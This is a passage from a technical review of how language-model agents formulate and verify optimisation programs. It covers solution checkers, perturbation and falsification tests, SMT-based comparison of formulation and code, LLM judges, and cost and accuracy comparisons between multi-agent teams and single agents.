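The calculation also assumes that every problem is equally hard. Suppose instead that the agent is right 95 percent of the time on half of the problems and 25 percent on the rest, which still averages 60 percent. With the generated checker, accepted programs would be correct for 98 percent of the easy problems but only 45 percent of the hard ones, or 72 percent overall. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) concludes that the agent should stop retrying at some point, because the easy tasks are finished within a few attempts and a program that passes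 on the remaining ones is more likely to be wrong.

### Shared misreadings

A more serious weakness of the formula is that it gives every wrong program the same chance of detection. But a checker written by the same model may misread the problem in the same way as the program. If both overlook the rule about A1 and B2, the checker accepts A1, B1 and B2 at a capacity of 15 every time. Repeated attempts make this worse, because the checker rejects other mistakes but accepts this one.

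Suppose a third of the wrong programs contain a misreading that the checker shares, and the checker detects 70 percent of the rest. Overall detection then falls from 70 to 47 percent, and the share of accepted programs that are correct falls from 79 to 68 percent. A third may be realistic, since Iyengar found that about a third of the wrong answers to a set of maths problems fooled at least six of eight language-model judges.

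Adding checkers helps less when they share a program's misreading. With three independent checkers and a majority vote, 85 percent of the accepted programs would be correct. If all three share the misreading in a third of the wrong programs, 73 percent of the accepted programs would be correct.

More votes can even lower the share of accepted programs that are correct. Suppose each judge has a 95 percent chance of approving a correct program and a 60 percent chance of approving a wrong one. The share is 70.4 percent with one judge and 69.7 percent with a majority of three. A very large panel would approve everything, because most of its members approve each wrong program, and the share would return to 60 percent. Iyengar shows that extra votes lower the ceiling whenever they increase wrong approvals by a larger factor than right ones. Real judges met this condition on the maths problems but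 not on a set of science questions.

Keeping the program out of the checker's prompt removes one source of shared error. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five language models write tests for faulty Python programs. Tests written from the task description alone caught 25 percent of the faults, while tests written after the faulty code caught about 14 percent. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the difference. Both rates are low partly because the researchers chose faults that are hard to expose.

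A checker written from the description can still repeat a misreading of it. Using a different language model may help. Dastidar evaluated a spreadsheet-editing system sold by his own company. In this system, a small, specially trained model compared recalculated spreadsheets with the user's request. This check rescued 6 of 400 tasks, compared with only 2 when the large model that had edited the spreadsheets made the comparison instead. These numbers are too small to settle whether a different model helps. A client can provide a more independent test by working out one small case by hand, as long as the doubtful rule affects the answer, as the rule about A1 and B2 does when the capacity is 15.

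## Checking that the program states the intended problem

A solution checker tests one answer at a time, but clients usually rerun a program whenever their data change, and a program that returned the right load this week may return a wrong one next week. Several research groups therefore test the program itself. They vary its data and see how the answer changes, compare the code with the written formulation, or ask a language model whether the code and formulation match the description.

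### Three faults that can stay hidden

Suppose three programs for the four-item problem contain one fault each. One omits the rule about A1 and B2, another has A1's weight as 3 instead of 6, and the last has the capacity inequality reversed, so the load must weigh at least the capacity. Their optimal values are:

| Capacity | Correct program | Rule missing | A1's weight entered as 3 | Inequality reversed |
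|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46 | 46 | 46 | 58 |
| 11 | 46 | 46 | 58 | 58 |
| 14 | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| 15 | 58 | 61 | 58 | infeasible |

As in the earlier example, the missing rule changes the answer at a capacity of 15 but not at 10. The wrong weight doesn't change the answer at 10 either, but at 11 the program packs A1, A2 and B1, which it calculates to weigh 11 but actually weigh 14. With the inequality reversed, a higher capacity makes the constraint harder to satisfy. The program overloads the bag at 10, and at 15 no permitted load is heavy enough.

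At a capacity of 14, all four programs return the correct load of A1, A2 and B1, so neither a solution checker nor a comparison with the right answer could distinguish them. The solver reports "optimal" in every cell except the last.

Zhang and colleagues, who developed ORSMT, measured how often comparing optimal values fails to detect that a formulation states a different problem. They made single changes to reference formulations and proved that 10,781 of the changes altered the problem. Comparing optimal values missed 44 percent of these changes and 54 percent of the deleted constraints.

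### ReLoop: does the answer respond?

*ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) looks for missing constraints and costs by making extreme changes to the data. It also introduces RetailOpt-190, a benchmark of 190 inventory problems whose requirements interact. For example, a short shelf life limits how much stock a shop can hold, which may conflict with a long delivery time. Programs written by DeepSeek-V3.2 found a feasible solution for 91.1 percent of these problems, but the right objective value for only one.

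ReLoop works as follows:

1. **Write.** A single prompt asks the model to list the requirements, write the formulation, write the code and compare the code with the description. For each variable, the model has to decide whether fractions make sense (can a shop order 2.7 pallets?).
2. **Run.** If the program crashes, the model gets the error. If it is infeasible, the solver identifies a minimal set of conflicting constraints, and the model gets their names.
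3. **Probe.** The model lists the constraints and objective terms that the description calls for. Software then changes the number behind each one and solves again. It multiplies capacities and costs by 0.001, demands and revenues by 100, and other numbers by 0.01.
4. **Compare.** If z is the original objective value and z′ the new one, the response is r = |z′ − z| / |z|. Below 5 percent, ReLoop treats the constraint or term as missing and asks for a repair. Between 5 and 30 percent, it only records the result. A larger response, or an infeasible problem, counts as a pass.
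5. **Repair.** ReLoop keeps the repaired program unless it fails to run or its objective value differs from the old one by more than 4 percent.

In the four-item problem, the probe cuts the capacity from 10 to 0.01. The correct program then returns an empty bag, so the total value falls by 100 percent. A program without the capacity constraint returns 58 both times and gets a warning. So does the program with the reversed inequality, since any nonempty load weighs more than 0.01. The program with the wrong weight passes because its result still changes with the capacity. The probe cannot detect the missing rule about A1 and B2 because the description gives no number to change for that rule.

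The test can also flag a correct program. Suppose the van that carries the bag has its own weight limit of 20,000. The test multiplies this limit by 0.001, which gives 20, still more than the bag can hold. The value stays at 46, so ReLoop reports that the van's limit is missing.

The 4 percent rule in step 5 protects correct programs from bad repairs, but it would also block many good repairs. Restoring a missing capacity constraint in the four-item program lowers the value from 58 to 46, a 21 percent change, so ReLoop would revert to the faulty version.

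These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6, with each row adding one part of the system:

| Version | RetailOpt-190: feasible solution (%) | RetailOpt-190: correct (%) | ComplexLP: correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 72.1 | 22.6 | 70.4 |
| Structured prompt | 93.7 | 31.1 | 73.9 |
| Repair of failed runs | 99.5 | 31.1 | 75.4 |
| Probes | 100.0 | 31.1 | 79.8 |

On ComplexLP, the probes led to 11 corrections and broke two correct programs, but they added no correct answers on the retail problems. Lian and colleagues explain that errors on ComplexLP often come from a single missing constraint or cost, which a probe can find. On the retail problems, the models tend to set up the whole problem differently, and the resulting program responds plausibly to every change.

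The retail columns also show that much of the repair work turned obvious failures into wrong answers that are harder to notice. With the plain prompt, about half of the programs returned a feasible solution with the wrong value, and more than a quarter returned no solution. With the full system, every program returned a solution, but 69 percent were wrong.

The structured prompt does not suit every model. On ComplexLP, the score of OptMATH, a model fine-tuned for optimisation problems, fell from 56.2 to 30.0 percent when the prompt required the four stages, and the rest of ReLoop recovered only one percentage point.

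### Tests that a correct program must pass

ReLoop checks only whether the answer changes, whereas Li and Hai, in their falsification tests of July 2026, use optimisation theory to work out how it must change. Each number in a description has a role, such as a capacity, a requirement, a cost or an amount used per unit. If the program uses every number in its proper role, certain responses are impossible, so any one of them proves that something is wrong.

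The direction test checks whether the best value moves the right way when an input changes. Raising a capacity can never lower the best value, because every load that fitted before still fits. Raising an item's weight can never increase the best value, because any load that fits with the heavier item also fitted with the lighter one. The reversed program fails this test because raising the capacity from 14 to 15 makes the problem infeasible.

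**Curvature.** If items can be split, each extra unit of capacity adds no more value than the one before. In the four-item problem, the first 6 units add 5 each (A1), the next 4 add 4 each (B1), the next 4 add 3 each (A2), and any more add nothing. This must hold because half of the best load for a capacity of 6 and half of the best load for 14 together fit a capacity of 10. The best value at 10, which is 46, therefore cannot be below the average of the best values at 6 and 14, which are 30 and 58. The pattern can fail when items must stay whole. The best values at capacities of 10, 12 and 14 are then 46, 46 and 58, so the first 2 extra units add nothing and the next 2 add 12. Li and Hai therefore allow fractions for this test, even if the program requires whole items.

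**Extreme values.** Making an item too heavy for the bag should have the same effect as removing it. If A1's weight becomes a million, a correct program must return B1 with B2, worth 31, which is the best load without A1. A program with the weight 3 typed into its code still returns 46. This test therefore exposes the fault even at a capacity of 10, where the answer looks right before the change. In a problem that minimises cost, the minimum must be zero when every requirement is zero, provided that nothing else forces spending.

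Another extreme test cuts a capacity to zero or makes a requirement enormous, then checks that the problem becomes infeasible. The four-item problem would stay feasible, because the empty bag is always allowed. Li and Hai first make the same change in a trusted formulation and apply the test only if that formulation becomes infeasible, which avoids the false alarm about the van.

**Exchange.** Swapping all the data of two items that play the same part in a problem cannot change the best value, because the swap only changes their names. A1 and B2 qualify, since each has a weight and a value and both appear in the same rule. Suppose a unit error makes the program halve any weight it receives for A1. At a capacity of 11, it returns 58 before the swap and 46 after, which proves that it treats the two items differently. At a capacity of 10, it returns 46 both times and passes the test despite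 the error.

### How much the tests catch

Li and Hai ran the tests on 326 correct formulations from NL4OPT, a set of short word problems, and flagged none of them. The threshold test that did badly as a filter before voting flagged 54.9 percent of the same formulations. That test copies ReLoop's detection rule but not its safeguards during repair. Li and Hai prove that adjusting the threshold cannot solve the problem, because any threshold above zero flags some correct programs and a threshold of zero flags nothing.

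They then made 6,947 copies with one deliberate change each. The table shows the percentage of copies that each method flagged. "With a reference" means that the tests could consult a trusted formulation, and "without" means that they had only the roles of the numbers and the program itself:

| Change | Tests with a reference | Tests without | Threshold test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise and maximise swapped | 100.0 | 100.0 | 56.4 |
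| Inequality reversed | 73.3 | 49.6 | 63.6 |
| Term left out of the objective | 44.2 | 19.9 | 89.8 |
| Constraint omitted | 42.9 | 0.0 | 86.8 |
| Two limits swapped | 41.4 | 16.5 | 62.9 |
| **These five core errors together** | **56.1** | **about 29** | **about 74** |
| One number multiplied by 10 | 38.8 | 38.5 | 78.4 |
| Whole objective doubled | 0.0 | 0.0 | 54.9 |
| Redundant constraint added | 0.0 | 0.0 | 54.9 |

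The threshold test flags more faults, but it also flags 54.9 percent of correct formulations, so its fault-detection figures mean little on their own. It hardly distinguishes a correct program from one that minimises instead of maximising.

The tests are most useful when comparing answers fails to reveal a fault. Of the copies with a fault that, according to the theory, the tests can detect, 1,321 still had the right objective value on the original data. With a reference, the tests caught 40.4 percent of these 1,321.

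Li and Hai also prove that some faults will always escape:

- **A rescaled objective.** Doubling every item's value leaves the best load the same, so no comparison of responses can reveal it. The choice is still right, although the reported value is wrong.
- **A constraint that never matters on the tested data.** If a program contains an invented limit of 100 on the total weight, no test with a smaller capacity will expose it.
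- **One number off by a constant factor.** The halved weight still makes the program respond in the right direction and with the right curvature. Only an exchange can expose it, and many numbers have no partner to swap with.
- **An omitted constraint, when there is no reference.** The tests read the structure from the program, and a program without the constraint is consistent with itself.

The last of these is the most serious in practice, because programs so often omit requirements. Even with a reference, the tests cannot check the rule about A1 and B2, because it has no number for them to change.

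The same weakness appears in a larger example. A bakery chain must decide which of three depots to operate and how to supply four shops, and the best plan costs $2,760. When Li and Hai swapped the capacity of one depot, Brook, with a shop's requirement, the tests identified both numbers. When they deleted the constraint that Brook can ship only if it is operating, the tests found nothing, although the cost fell to $2,150 because the new plan uses Brook without including the $610 it costs to operate.

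### When a model has to supply the roles

The lack of false alarms on the 326 correct formulations depends on knowing the role of every number. Those roles came from the benchmark's annotations, but in normal use a language model has to extract them from the description.

Li and Hai divide this work into two steps. One model call lists each number with its role and the item it belongs to. Software then checks that every listed value appears in the text, so it would reject a weight of 3 for A1 if the text contains no 3, but accept a 4 copied from the wrong line. A second call writes the formulation and must refer to the numbers by their labels, so the model can't type a value straight into a constraint.

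With Qwen2.5-7B, 562 of the formulations for NL4OPT had the right objective value, and the tests flagged 155 of them. Li and Hai compared all 155 with the original text, using a language model first and then human review of the important or doubtful cases:

| Finding | Cases | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The flag identified a genuine misuse of a number | 5 | 3.2 |
| The flag came from a wrong role, but the formulation had another structural fault | 31 | 20.0 |
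| The flag came from a wrong role, and the formulation was faithful to the text | 119 | 76.8 |

Of the flagged formulations, 23.2 percent had real structural defects, and the test found most of these by luck. In the other flagged formulations, the model had typically mistaken an amount per unit for a total requirement, or treated a cost in a budget limit as part of the objective. The mathematics is still valid, but it proves only that the formulation and the extracted roles do not match.

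Li and Hai reduce the problem by skipping a test when a number appears in a different kind of place in the program than its role implies. This cut the flags on NL4OPT formulations with the right value from 155 to 13, but the share of formulations with the wrong value that the tests caught also fell, from 27.6 to 15.9 percent. An agent that will repair whatever the tests flag should probably skip these tests, while a person who can look at each flag may prefer to run them all. Running time hardly matters to the choice, because a full set of tests needs about 25 solver runs and takes 0.014 seconds on these small problems.

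### ORSMT: comparing the mathematics with the code

The written formulation is another source of evidence about what the program should do. ORSMT, the system by Zhang and colleagues, converts it into logical formulas, runs the program to capture the constraints it actually passes to the solver, and converts those too. An SMT solver then searches for three kinds of counterexample:

- a solution that the written formulation allows and the program forbids
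- a solution that the program allows and the written formulation forbids
- two solutions that the objectives rank differently

If the solver proves that no discrepancy exists, the program and the written formulation state the same problem for these data, even if their variables or redundant constraints differ. This is a much stronger test than comparing answers. Suppose the written four-item formulation includes the rule about A1 and B2 and the program omits it. At a capacity of 11, both give 46, but ORSMT still finds the discrepancy because only the program allows A1 with B2. At a capacity of 10, it would find nothing, since A1 and B2 together are too heavy under either version. The proof covers only the current data, so the comparison has to run again when the data change.

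In one benchmark problem, a company divides limited wood and steel among toy boats, planes, trains and trucks. The written formulation required at least as many planes as boats, but the code reversed this constraint. Both versions had the same best answer, 89 trains with a total value of 623, which matched the reference. ReLoop accepted the program, but ORSMT found that the formulation allowed a plan the code ruled out, which was to make one plane and nothing else.

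When the two disagree, or one is missing or unusable, ORSMT can generate one from the other using ordinary software instead of a language model, normally starting from the mathematics. It can also give the counterexample to a language model and ask for a revision.

The checks are practical for problems of moderate size. Within ten seconds, ORSMT returned a verdict on 343 of 345 problems with 25 to 99 constraints, but on only 4 of 14 with a thousand or more. It covers linear constraints and objectives, and it returns no verdict if it can't match the variables in the two versions.

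### Why agreement is not correctness

Zhang and colleagues applied ORSMT to 3,034 problems, each attempted by six sizes of Qwen2.5. The share of outputs whose mathematics and code agreed rose from 43.2 to 88.2 percent. The share that agreed and had the right answer rose only from 25.2 to 40.2 percent, so more than half of the matching outputs lacked a correct answer.

Software can translate any formulation, even a wrong one, into matching code, so agreement between the two is easy to produce. This translation raised the number of matching pairs from 7,867 to 15,724 before ORSMT applied its final selection rule. In 1,717 of these pairs, the formulation and the code both came out infeasible, although only two of the 3,034 problems are infeasible.

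The selection rule also limits how many answers ORSMT can correct. If the original program returned a finite objective value, ORSMT keeps that value and builds a matching pair around it. This preserves correct answers, but it also preserves wrong values that a program returned without any error, and ORSMT then writes mathematics to match them. The 2,378 newly correct answers must therefore come from outputs that had no finite value, for example because the code had crashed.

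When Zhang and colleagues added ORSMT to two existing systems, the benefit depended on the kinds of errors each system had been making. OptiMUS-0.3 gained 825 matching outputs and 552 correct answers. OptiMind, which uses a model trained for this kind of work, was already right much more often. It gained 683 matching outputs but only 19 correct answers.

One of their examples shows how an omission can go undetected when the written formulation and the code share it. The task was to choose quantities of four tour packages, costing $100, $200, $300 and $400, at the lowest total cost. The description set two capacity limits and two quality minimums. The formulation contained one of the capacity limits and the code contained both, but neither contained the quality minimums, so the program returned a solution with no packages and a cost of zero.

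ORSMT detected the missing capacity limit and made the mathematics and the code agree again. The answer was still zero, and comparing the two further could not have improved it because both lacked the quality requirements. Only a check against the problem description restored those requirements and gave the correct plan of 34 of the first package and 43 of the third, at a cost of $16,300.

ORSMT can prove that a formulation meets a requirement if someone has written that requirement in formal logic. The formal requirements in this study came from published reference formulations, which a client wouldn't have. Even with these requirements, a separate check of 654 pairs of formulation and code was inconclusive for 232. It confirmed every requirement for 293 pairs and found that 54 broke a stated requirement and 75 broke only a convention for excluding equivalent solutions.

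### Asking a language model to compare

Without formal requirements, a language model usually has to check the program against the description. Zhang and colleagues tried two sets of instructions for this check on the same 1,452 candidates. In the first, they asked the model for an overall judgement of the formulation and its solution. In the second, they required it to go through every constraint, variable and objective term, quote the sentence that justified each one, and list any requirement that no constraint covered.

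| Review | Wrong candidates flagged (of 576) | Correct candidates flagged (of 876) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall judgement | 11 | 9 |
| Constraint by constraint | 410 | 373 |

The overall review approved almost every candidate. The detailed review caught 71 percent of the wrong candidates but also rejected 43 percent of the correct ones. ORSMT adopted 231 of the resulting revisions after formal checks and a second review, and the number of correct answers among these rose from 134 to 174. The detailed review was therefore useful, but only because the system did not accept every proposed change.

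Opt-Verifier uses language-model agents to check both the formulation and the solution. One agent translates the finished formulation back into the format of the structural record that guided the modelling, and an evaluator compares the two records. Liu and colleagues took this idea from machine translation, where translating a sentence back into its original language can expose a mistake. Of the two agents that check the solution, one explains the numbers in terms of the original problem, and the other looks for absurdities, such as more water leaving a reservoir than entering it.

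With GPT-4o-mini, removing either check lowered accuracy:

| Version | ComplexLP (%) | IndustryOR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 66.7 | 45.0 |
| Without the check on the solution | 53.1 | 41.0 |
| Without the check on the structure | 55.2 | 29.0 |

The two checks can catch different errors. Suppose the agent that writes the original record overlooks the rule about A1 and B2, and the formulation omits it too. The translation back will also lack the rule, so the structures will agree. At a capacity of 15, the agents that examine the solution may still catch the error, because they see the original description and a load containing both items. At a capacity of 10, the load they see is correct, so it does not reveal the missing rule.

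Liu and colleagues' own test of the verifier does not cover this weakness. The evaluator compared each structure with one that people had verified, so the test could not reveal a misreading by the agent that normally supplies the structure for comparison. The test used 30 correct formulations and 270 faulty versions, made by deleting or rewriting parts of the correct ones. The structural check had a precision of 83 to 92 percent, depending on difficulty, and the check on the solution had a precision of 86 to 93 percent. The high share of faulty examples inflates these figures. If precision means the share of rejected formulations that were faulty, a verifier that rejected all 300 would score 90 percent.

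A critic can also get simple facts wrong. In one problem from BWOR, five companies each had to be assigned to a different shop, and the program found the cheapest assignment, at a cost of 34. Zhang and colleagues' reproduction of Opt-Verifier rejected it and proposed an alternative with costs of 4, 9, 12, 6 and 6. The critic gave the total as 34, but it is 37. A system should use code to recalculate any counterexample from a critic before changing the program.

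TriVAL, as Li and Hai describe it, extends model-based review to three stages, with language models validating the specification, then the formulation, then the code. Checking the specification separately should help catch a misreading before other agents build on it, but the reviewing model can misread the same sentence.

The formal tests and a strong judge work reasonably well together, although the judge finds most of the faults. Li and Hai combined their tests with a five-judgement vote by DeepSeek-V4-Flash in a trial on 108 formulations with faults that the tests could in principle detect. Both methods caught 62 of the faults, the judge alone caught another 43, and the tests alone caught one. The tests were still useful for deciding how to respond, because they flagged no correct formulations and each flag identified the number and the broken relation, so an agent could act on it directly.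 Because the judge sometimes rejects correct formulations, a fault that it alone reports needs to be checked again before anyone changes the program.

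## Comparing several agents with one agent and one call

A team of agents usually makes more model calls than a single agent, and it may have tools or retries that the single agent lacks. If the team scores higher, the extra calls or tools can explain the gain just as well as the division of work.

### What to hold equal

Every system in a comparison needs the same language model, data and documentation, and the same permission to run code and read error messages. A direct call has no tools by definition, so comparing it with a team also tests the effect of the tools and extra turns. Only a comparison between the team and a single agent with the same tools can isolate the effect of dividing the work.

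The systems also need the same budget, which researchers measure in different ways. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) fixed the number of tokens a system could spend on reasoning. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) limited all the tokens the agents wrote, because its single agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote. If the limit also counted tokens read, a team would spend much of its allowance rereading shared instructions. But rereading costs money too, so a comparison should report input tokens, output tokens, time and price.

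Several independent attempts by one model, followed by a vote, can be hard to beat. Yang and Shi cite a 2026 study by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which automatically designed teams mostly did worse than a vote over five answers from one model, while costing up to ten times as much.

Language models give different output each time, so comparing a team of agents with a single agent takes more than one run of each. It also helps to give both the same problems and count those that only one of them solves. Suppose that, out of 100 problems, the team alone solves 12 and the single agent alone solves 8. The team leads by four points, but if a coin toss decided each of those 20 problems, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time.

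Errors in a benchmark can make its scores wrong. In *CP-Agent*, Szeider (2025) corrected 19 reference formulations and clarified 31 descriptions in CP-Bench, a collection of 101 constraint problems. Nine of the 19 had logic errors. The other ten contained constraints that exclude equivalent solutions, which can help a solver but make a checker reject correct answers. For instance, if the four-item problem had two identical copies of B1, such a reference might allow the second copy only when the first is in the bag. It would then reject A1 with the second copy, although that load is just as good as A1 with the first.

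The unclear descriptions caused similar trouble. One used the term "magic square" when the problem required a magic sequence. Another didn't specify whether to round or truncate distances, a choice that can change the shortest route.

Faulty reference answers lower scores and shrink the measured differences between systems. If one problem in ten were impossible to pass because of these errors, true success rates of 90 and 80 percent would appear as 81 and 72. The errors could also favour a system whose designers tuned it on the same benchmark and so taught it to reproduce them.

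Comparing optimal values alone isn't enough either, since it missed 44 percent of the altered formulations in the ORSMT study. A better test requires the right objective value and a solution that meets every requirement, on several data sets chosen so that each requirement affects the answer at least once. For the four-item problem, that means testing a capacity of 15 as well as 10.

### Time and tokens

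Agents running in parallel take as long as the slowest one, rather than the sum of their times. Three agents that take 60, 90 and 150 seconds need 300 seconds in sequence and 150 in parallel. A long delay becomes more likely as the number of parallel calls grows. If each call has an independent 10 percent chance of a long delay, six calls have a 47 percent chance of at least one. A system can avoid some of this waiting by stopping as soon as one program passes its checks.

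Token use grows faster than the number of calls, because an agent's model usually reads the whole conversation again each time. If the first call reads B tokens and each turn adds c more, then N calls read

NB + cN(N − 1)/2

tokens in total. With B = 10,000 and c = 5,000, ten calls read 325,000 tokens and five calls read 100,000.

Dividing the work can therefore save tokens. Two agents that make five calls each would read 200,000 tokens, plus the hand-off, which the second agent reads five times. The total would be less than the single agent's 325,000 if the hand-off were under 25,000 tokens. The saving shrinks or disappears if both agents need the same long documents or the team makes more calls overall. In the scheduling experiment by Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues, the team made about a fifth more documentation requests than the single agent and used 66 percent more tokens.

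Providers often charge less for input text they have recently processed, so price doesn't rise in proportion to input tokens. Yang and Shi calculated that ignoring this discount would have overstated the cost of one of their agents by 42 percent.

### Cost per correct program

A cheap attempt is poor value if it rarely succeeds. Dividing the average cost of an attempt by the success rate gives the cost per correct program. For the scheduling experiment, in which no workflow could run its own code, the results are:

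| | Direct call | Single agent | Formulator and coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds, all six problems | 959 | 775 | 624 |
| Seconds, without the two largest problems | 603 | 457 | 417 |
| Tokens, all six problems | 81,000 | 1.32 million | 1.23 million |

The team was the fastest by this measure. It beat the single agent by 19 percent, or by 9 percent without the two largest warehouse problems. Direct calls used about a fifteenth as many tokens as the team.

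The choice of model affected token use more than the choice between one agent and two. With the formulator and coder, Gemini 2.5 Pro used about 0.27 million tokens per correct program and DeepSeek V4 Pro used about 2.6 million. Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues estimate that generating one program costs roughly $0.30 to $1, which is small compared with the cost of an expert's time.

Direct calls use so few tokens that a user could make several. If each succeeds 14.8 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of six succeeds is 1 − 0.852⁶, or about 62 percent. That would slightly exceed the team's 59.3 percent with a tenth of its tokens. The calculation assumes that every problem is equally hard for a direct call, that attempts fail independently, and that the user can recognise a correct program.

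The first assumption is badly wrong. The next table applies the same formula to each problem separately:

| Problem | Direct calls correct (of 9) | Chance that one of six succeeds (%) | Team's success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottling line | 1 | 51 | 78 |
| Machining workshop | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Injection moulding | 2 | 78 | 67 |
| Warehouse, one vehicle | 4 | 97 | 78 |
| Warehouse, limited stock | 1 | 51 | 33 |
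| Warehouse, two vehicles | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | | **46** | **59** |

On these figures, six calls would beat the team on three problems but fall well short of it on average. Matching the team would take 14 calls, which would still use less than a quarter of the team's tokens. The rates are very uncertain because each problem had only nine attempts. Nine failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 28 percent.

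The machining workshop shows why repeating a direct call may not help. All nine direct calls formulated the problem correctly but produced code that failed, while the team's nine programs all worked. Attempts by the same model also tend to repeat its mistakes, which undermines the assumption that the attempts are independent. Across the whole experiment, five recurrent mistakes accounted for more than half of the coding errors. Showing the model an error message or one page of documentation may therefore help more than another attempt.

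A client has no reference value to compare with, but could usually recognise a correct program because nearly all the faulty ones crashed or returned nothing. Only 9 of the 54 programs from direct calls ran to the end and reported an objective value, and 8 of these were correct. A user who ran all six programs and kept one that finished would therefore usually choose well, at least on problems like these. But a fair comparison would have to let the agents run their code too.

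### A single agent that solved every problem

Szeider tested CP-Agent, a single agent that can run the code it writes. It works in a Python session that keeps variables between code executions, so it can build a program piece by piece and test each part. It writes formulations with CPMpy, a Python library that can pass them to several kinds of solver. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, CP-Agent solved all 101 problems in the corrected CP-Bench in each of three runs.

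The average problem took 52 seconds and used 37,000 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens. The most demanding one took nine minutes and used 28 code runs and 737,000 input tokens.

One of the problems was a puzzle in which letters stand for digits in a sum of two 20-digit numbers. The agent first represented each number as a single variable and got an error, because the solver can't handle values that large. It then rewrote the formulation to add the numbers column by column, with a variable for each carried digit. The error message prompted this change without a second agent reviewing the program.

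The best result in the original CP-Bench study was 70 percent, from a fixed sequence of steps with repeated sampling and self-verification. That system used GPT-4 Turbo and was tested on the uncorrected problems, so the 30-point difference doesn't measure the benefit of using an agent. Szeider also didn't test a team, but the agent's perfect score means a team could only be faster or cheaper on these problems, not more accurate.

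Five other models did nearly as well on a sample of ten problems, with success rates of 80 to 97 percent. Most of the failures with the three weakest models came from a basketball timetable that combines nine kinds of constraint. These are textbook problems and puzzles with complete descriptions, so they don't test finding out what a client wants or solving instances too large for a straightforward solver call.

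Longer instructions and a to-do list didn't reliably help the agent. An 800-line prompt with modelling procedures and debugging advice did no better than one of under 50 lines. Szeider also gave the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 a to-do list tool. On 20 easy problems, the list almost tripled token use and added one success in 60 runs. On 20 hard problems, successes fell from 52 to 45 out of 60, although the list helped with three problems that the agent had mostly failed without it. Planning and tracking the work can be a burden even for a single agent.

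### Comparisons on general tasks

Larger studies have compared single agents with teams, but on general tasks such as maths questions, coding, web research and customer service. These studies can show how teams tend to succeed or fail, but their percentages don't carry over to combinatorial problems.

Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, rebuilt six multi-agent systems on the same software as a single agent, with GPT-4.1 in every role. They ran each system three times on 3,302 tasks from ten benchmarks, and once on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require web research, reading files and using tools:

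| System | Ten benchmarks: correct (%) | Ten benchmarks: tokens per task | GAIA: correct (%) | GAIA: tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.7 | 24,000 | 37.6 | 460,000 |
| EvoAgent | 79.7 | 30,000 | 36.4 | 1,574,000 |
| ChatEval | 74.9 | 103,000 | 38.2 | 1,887,000 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7 | 33,000 | 37.0 | 415,000 |
| Jarvis | 69.3 | 9,000 | 46.7 | 332,000 |
| CAMEL | 68.6 | 8,000 | 39.4 | 469,000 |
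| AutoGen | 67.9 | 12,000 | 35.8 | 383,000 |

Only EvoAgent, which evolves its agents' prompts, beat the single agent on the ten benchmarks. About two thirds of its net gain came from one benchmark, BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks. On GAIA, it did slightly worse than the single agent and used more than three times as many tokens. Jarvis trailed the single agent by seven points on the ten benchmarks but led it by nine on GAIA, where it also used fewer tokens. Its division into planning, choosing tools and carrying out the tasks fits GAIA better than the ten benchmarks. The GAIA result comes from one run, so it needs repeating.

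The systems shared a limit on steps but not on tokens, since each design could start the underlying agent any number of times. ChatEval used over four times as many tokens as the single agent on the ten benchmarks and still scored lower. One reason may be that its discussions can make correct answers wrong. In 371 maths problems from one run, a correct first answer became a wrong final answer 36 times, and a wrong first answer became a correct final answer 6 times.

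Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to predict when a team will help. They tested nine models on six benchmarks, with a single agent and four team designs. In the simplest design, the agents work alone and software joins their outputs. The others have a coordinator, discussion among equals, or both. The table compares the single agent with whichever design did best:

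| Tasks | Single agent (%) | Best team design (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 |
| Office work | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| Web research | 31.8 | 34.7 |
| Command-line work | 34.4 | 35.0 |
| Repairing software | 52.2 | 51.1 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | 34.6 |

Averaged over all benchmarks and team designs, success was 0.3 percent lower for teams than for a single agent, but the effect varied with how well the work could be divided. In financial analysis, one agent can read company filings while another studies the news, and a coordinator combines their findings. In the Minecraft tasks, each action depends on the state left by the previous one, and many tasks need only a few actions. One team split a three-step crafting task among an agent to look up the recipe, an agent to check the inventory and an agent to do the crafting, although the first two jobs were unnecessary.

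In a combinatorial problem, agents can read separate data files or try several heuristics in parallel, but the constraints and the code have to use the same set of variables.

One agent also achieved about three times as many successes per token as a team with a coordinator, although their success rates were almost equal, at 46.6 and 46.3 percent. This is hard to reconcile with the statement by Kim and colleagues that all systems had the same reasoning-token budget. Either the successes-per-token figure and the budget must count different tokens, or the budgets were matched less closely than the statement suggests.

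Kim and colleagues based their classification of errors on a study by Cemri and colleagues, who identified 14 ways in which multi-agent systems fail. The main groups are faulty specifications, misunderstandings between agents and inadequate verification. A coordinator reduced the rate of omitted context from between 15.8 and 25.2 percent for a single agent to 8.3 percent. That would be valuable in formulation, where missing requirements are a common error. But the design with both a coordinator and discussion had coordination failures in 12.4 percent of cases, so more communication can also create errors.

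In their equal-budget study, Tran and Kiela found that a single agent matched or beat several team designs on questions that require linking facts. They explain this with the data processing inequality, which states that processing a message cannot add information about its source. An agent that reads another's summary therefore has no more information about the problem than one that reads the original. The argument assumes that the single agent uses its context perfectly. When a long context makes it overlook details, a team can match it.

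Yang and Shi compared a single agent with a team of three on customer-service tasks, which involve talking to a simulated customer and changing records in a database. In the team, one agent planned and talked, another operated the database and the third interpreted company policy. For each combination of model and task area, the team's limit on output tokens was four times the 75th percentile of the single agent's usage. Of the 13 combinations that met the basic checks, the team did worse than the single agent in 12 and about equally well in one. Without a limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many output tokens.

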